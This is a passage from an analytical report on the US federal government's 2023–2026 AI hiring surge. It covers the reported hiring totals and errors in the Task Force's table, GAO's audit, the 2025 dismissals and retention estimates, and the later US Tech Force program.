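The problems of pay and planning also remain. In January 2026, the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the civil service, called for salaries based on occupation and the market in *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies*. This was a bigger change than the higher pay limits OPM had proposed. The Partnership also said Congress was still not getting enough information from agencies about their occupations and talent gaps. Ho had made a similar complaint two years earlier.

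Hiring is still slow. OPM's chief information officer wrote in August 2026 that the federal government took an average of 87 days to hire someone, and that "the current process is not working". That is less than half of Hsiang's figure, but it is an average for the whole government and does not show how long AI specialists wait. OPM's latest remedy is guidance on using AI in hiring.

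## What the officials reported and what became of the people hired

The Biden administration reported that the surge had brought more than 172 people into government by the end of March 2024, more than 200 by July and about 250 by October. These totals are probably roughly right, but it is much harder to work out how many of these people agencies would have hired anyway, or how many worked on AI itself. Most of those hired had left by the end of 2025, though the best-known estimate of departures may be too high.

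### The totals and the plans

The first total comes from the report that the AI and Tech Talent Task Force sent Biden in April 2024. The figure of more than 200 comes from a White House fact sheet of 26 July, according to Government Executive. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) notes that the White House gave the figure of 250 in October. On 12 November, OPM (2024) announced that the surge had brought in "over 250 AI Practitioners" over the preceding year.

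The Task Force signed its report collectively and OPM's fact sheet is unsigned, so these numbers come from the offices, not from Prabhakar, Hsiang, Ahuja or Shriver personally. OPM's total of "AI Practitioners" probably still included the lawyers, managers and recruiters whom the Task Force had counted as "AI-enabling", although the new label sounds like it means people who build AI.

The tech talent programs planned to hire 72 more people by the end of August 2024, which would have brought the total to about 244. Agencies planned to hire more than 500 on their own between September 2024 and September 2025. They told the Task Force that even after those hires, they would need over 350 more people to meet their current needs.

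In August 2024, the General Services Administration welcomed 70 new Digital Corps fellows, more than 40 of them to work on AI projects (GSA, 2024). This was fairly close to the plan for 80 fellows, 52 of them in AI or AI-enabling jobs.

If the total was 250 in October, the surge had added about 78 people since March. The Digital Corps supplied more than 40 of them, and the other two programs up to 20. Agencies would have hired fewer than 20 people on their own in about six months, after hiring more than 150 in the first five. The published totals are minimums, so the true number may be higher. Still, agencies needed to hire almost 40 people a month to reach 500 by September 2025, and their hiring seems to have slowed well before the change of president.

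### The April 2024 table

The Task Force set out its count in a table:

| Hiring route | Change in applicants | Hired by 31 March 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 | Planned, September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDS | 2,325% | 1 | 7 | Undecided |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 | Undecided |
| Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 | Undecided |
| Agencies' own hiring | About 200% | 150+ | No figure | 500+ |
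| Total | About 288% | 172+ | 72+ | 500+ |

The Task Force also wrote that the programs were "on track to bring in 94 by the summer". The 94 appears to be the 22 people the programs had already hired plus the 72 they planned to hire. Adding it to the 172 would therefore count 22 people twice and give 266 instead of the correct 244. GAO later described the 94 as "additional" to the agencies' 150, which gives the right total but makes it sound as if none of the 94 had started.

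The table shows a 2,325 percent rise in applicants at USDS, which had hired one person for an AI job. According to the Task Force, USDS had 3,109 new applicants, of whom 507 had AI or AI-enabling expertise. If the percentage is based on those 507, the number of such applicants rose from only about 21 in the earlier period. USDS hired 23 technologists, but the AI count excluded nearly all of them.

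The Task Force's figure of a 200 percent rise for agencies conflicts with its statement that applications for AI and AI-enabling jobs had "doubled". A 200 percent rise would mean that they had tripled. The Task Force may have meant 200 percent of the earlier level.

The Task Force also did not show how many of the people hired were AI specialists. It gave a breakdown only for the two fellowship programs, where AI-enabling fellows outnumbered AI-specific ones. It gave none for the 150 people agencies had hired, who made up most of the total. Agencies reported those numbers themselves, and two agencies could have classified the same economist differently depending on how strictly they applied the categories.

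In a footnote, the Task Force excluded the Defense Department from the plan for 500 hires, because Defense planned to hire over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling people by fiscal year 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal year 2025. Under these plans, most of the government's AI hiring would not be counted in the surge. The footnote does not make clear whether the 150 people already hired include any at Defense.

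The biggest gap is that the Task Force compared applications, but not hires, with earlier periods. Agencies hire data scientists, IT specialists and privacy lawyers every year, so some of the 150 would have joined without Biden's order. A count of hires in the same five months a year earlier would have given a rough idea of how many.

### Job fairs, money and tools

The Task Force gave the job fairs much of the credit. At the fall 2023 Tech to Gov event, 32 agencies advertised about 100 jobs to 4,500 people and hired over 100 people as a result. The Task Force did not report how many of them were hired for AI jobs. It counted over 800 technologists at the April 2024 fair, where Hsiang spoke. OPM later reported more than 1,700 "registered attendees" for the same fair, so perhaps half of those who signed up did not come. By October 2024, the fairs had over 2,000 people registered and about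 3,400 on the waiting list.

Agencies also needed money to pay the people they met. Besides the sums for USDS and OPM, Biden's budget for fiscal year 2025 included:

- $70 million for responsible AI projects at agencies and for chief AI officers
- $8 million to hire AI staff for digital service teams at eleven agencies
- $5 million for AI training at the General Services Administration
- $2 million to expand the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps

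These were requests to Congress, so agencies could not use them to hire anyone unless Congress acted. The Task Force also wanted Congress to remove a legal cap on the fund that supports the two fellowship programs. Removing the cap would have cost little in itself, because other agencies pay for many of the fellows they take.

New staff might also find that they lacked the tools to do their work. In the Task Force's small survey of federal employees, over half had no access to generative AI tools at work or did not know of any. About half could not get the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, and the same share said there was no clear way to request it.

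### What the auditors checked

In September 2024, GAO reported that agencies had "fully implemented" all 13 of the requirements it checked, seven of them about talent. GAO had chosen the 13 from more than 100 in Biden's order because they were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had a clear product.

This was a good result for the officials, but a narrow one, because GAO gave the top rating when an agency's evidence satisfied the wording of the requirement, even if the work was late. The General Services Administration, for example, got the top rating for publishing a plan to approve AI cloud services faster, although the plan was due in January 2024 and came out on 27 June.

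Some requirements were also minimal. Biden had told the Technology Modernization Board, which helps choose technology projects to fund, to "consider" giving priority to AI. The board was counted as having met this requirement because, according to officials, its members had discussed the idea at two meetings. The Task Force was counted as having met its own because Reed had convened it on 17 November 2023. It met weekly at first, then monthly from February 2024.

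An agency could meet requirements like these without hiring anyone. To judge the results, GAO would have had to check whether the recruits went to the areas Prabhakar and Young had chosen, and how long they stayed.

Officials told GAO that the Task Force had streamlined hiring, which had substantially increased the number of applicants. But the early jump in applications came before Ahuja issued the direct hire authority, so that authority cannot have caused it.

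### The dismissals of 2025

Before the 2024 election, Jennifer Anastasoff, who co-founded the organization behind the Tech to Gov fairs, told Government Executive that repealing the order's hiring section "would make an impact", because it mattered that a president had called for these skills. Trump later revoked the whole order, which removed the Task Force's legal basis but did not end anyone's job.

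Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, fired hundreds of recent technology hires, former officials told Bennett. These firings were part of a much larger dismissal of probationary staff and employees on fixed-term contracts. The surge's recruits were unusually vulnerable to dismissal because they had all joined after October 2023, so in February 2025 none had been in the job for much more than a year.

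The changes at USDS drew more attention. Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service in January, and the administration fired a third of its staff in February, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025). Another 21 resigned in protest that month. One of them, Naveen Eluthesen, wrote that he had helped millions of Americans keep their health insurance, according to Fortune (2025). Hsiang had described this kind of work when recruiting. But USDS had planned to hire only eight people for AI jobs by August 2024, so its losses can explain only a small part of what happened to the surge.

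The administration also planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the standards agency that housed the AI Safety Institute. Frazier overstated this as losing "500 AI experts". The 497 worked across the agency, some of them on subsidies for chip factories.

Mulligan, who had promoted the surge from OSTP, told Bennett that the administration had "denuded the government of talent" and that many people "will think twice about whether or not they want to work in government". Her anger is unsurprising, since she had helped build what the administration was taking apart, but her argument about future recruitment is strong. The surge had asked people to accept lower pay in return for meaningful work, and a steady job was one of the few other things the government could offer them.

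### How many recruits were left

Two estimates of how many of these hires were still in the federal government differ widely. Quirarte, the recruiter, told Bennett in April 2025 that she had helped hire about 250 AI experts and that about 10 percent, or about 25 people, remained. In December 2025 Scott Kupor, Trump's director of OPM, put the number at about 75. Reuters reported his figure in a story by Courtney Rozen, which Allwork.Space reprinted as *U.S. Government Moves to Hire 1,000 Engineers to Power AI Projects* (2025). Reuters compared it with "about 200 hires", a total from a 2024 statement by the Biden administration.

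On those numbers, 37 percent of the recruits remained, or 30 percent if the later total of 250 is used. Kupor's count is three times Quirarte's, although he gave it eight months later, when more people would be expected to have left.

Neither explained how they arrived at their number. Quirarte knew the recruits, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration and was estimating from outside. Kupor had access to personnel records, but he had a reason to prefer a higher figure. Some agencies did rehire people they had lost, though it would take a lot of rehiring to turn 25 people into 75. The Labor Department was bringing back 20 to 30 IT employees, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Trump's OPM director wants to attract tech talent* (2025).

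Figures from the Digital Corps suggest that Quirarte's 10 percent was too low. The program's director, Kuang (2026), reports in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 71 fellows finished the two-year program in the summer of 2026, and that 87 percent of them were staying on in full-time government jobs. They had very probably started in August 2024, since the program had not taken in a new class under Trump. More than 40 of the fellows who started then had joined to work on AI. If nearly all of them finished, at least 40 or so of the surge's recruits were still in government in April 2025.

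It may have been about right for recruits outside the Digital Corps. If 40 of Kupor's 75 were Digital Corps fellows, only about 35 of the other 210 recruits remained, or one in six. This calculation is rough because different people collected the figures in different ways, but it would explain why Quirarte, who looked mainly at people hired straight into agencies, saw so few who had stayed.

Not everyone who left lost their job in the purge. Most of the 34 Presidential Innovation Fellows recruited for 2024 would have finished their one-year terms by the end of 2025 no matter who was president. Nobody has published a count that separates people who were fired from those who resigned or finished their terms.

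### Kupor and the US Tech Force

Kupor gave his figure of 75 while launching his own hiring drive, the US Tech Force. It would recruit 1,000 engineers, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms in agencies. Companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir would train them and lend experienced managers.

He justified it by saying that government needed more young technologists and should stop expecting them to stay for 40 years. He told reporters he wanted more "fluidity" between public and private work, according to Axios. He also offered much better pay, with recruits earning roughly $150,000 to $200,000, while Digital Corps fellows in Washington started at $86,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The managers could keep their deferred pay from their companies, which worried ethics experts. Hsiang had raised the problem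 of pay in shares two years earlier.

Kupor said in Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) that Tech Force differed from earlier programs because agencies would hire the recruits directly. That distinguishes it from USDS but not from the surge, in which agencies had made most of the hires themselves. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, told Axios that Tech Force "seems to overlap a great deal with what USDS did" before the administration shut USDS down. By June 2026 Kupor was also promoting job postings shared by several agencies. Newhouse (2026) pointed out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration had used shared postings too.

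Kupor reported that about 25,000 people had expressed interest in the Tech Force, a number Reuters could not verify, according to The Standard's *Trumps AI hiring campaign draws interest from 25000 hopefuls*. He had wanted the first group in place by 31 March 2026, but in May only 10 of the program's 180 to 200 hires had started work. "I'm learning the government hiring process does take time," he told Nextgov/FCW.

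About 60 Tech Force hires had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the program was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach 1,000. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security program, wrote in August that veterans' preference was making it hard to hire Tech Force candidates. Ahuja's direct hire authority lets agencies fill some AI jobs without applying veterans' preference.

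The Tech Force's total of 500 people in eleven months is about twice what the surge reported for its first year, but the two totals count different kinds of workers. The Tech Force includes software engineers and data specialists who may not work on AI, while the surge included lawyers and recruiters who would not qualify for the Tech Force. The government also had many more technology employees to replace by then. Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) cites OPM data showing that nearly 20,000 left in 2025, or about 40 for every Tech Force engineer now at work.

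Kupor has admitted that some agencies may have cut "too close to the bone", but said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief Says Resignations Cut Too Deep for Some Agencies* that these cases were not the norm. At the Digital Corps graduation in July 2026, he told the fellows that the government "has starved for talent". The first Tech Force engineer started at OPM in spring 2026, so the first two-year terms will end in spring 2028.
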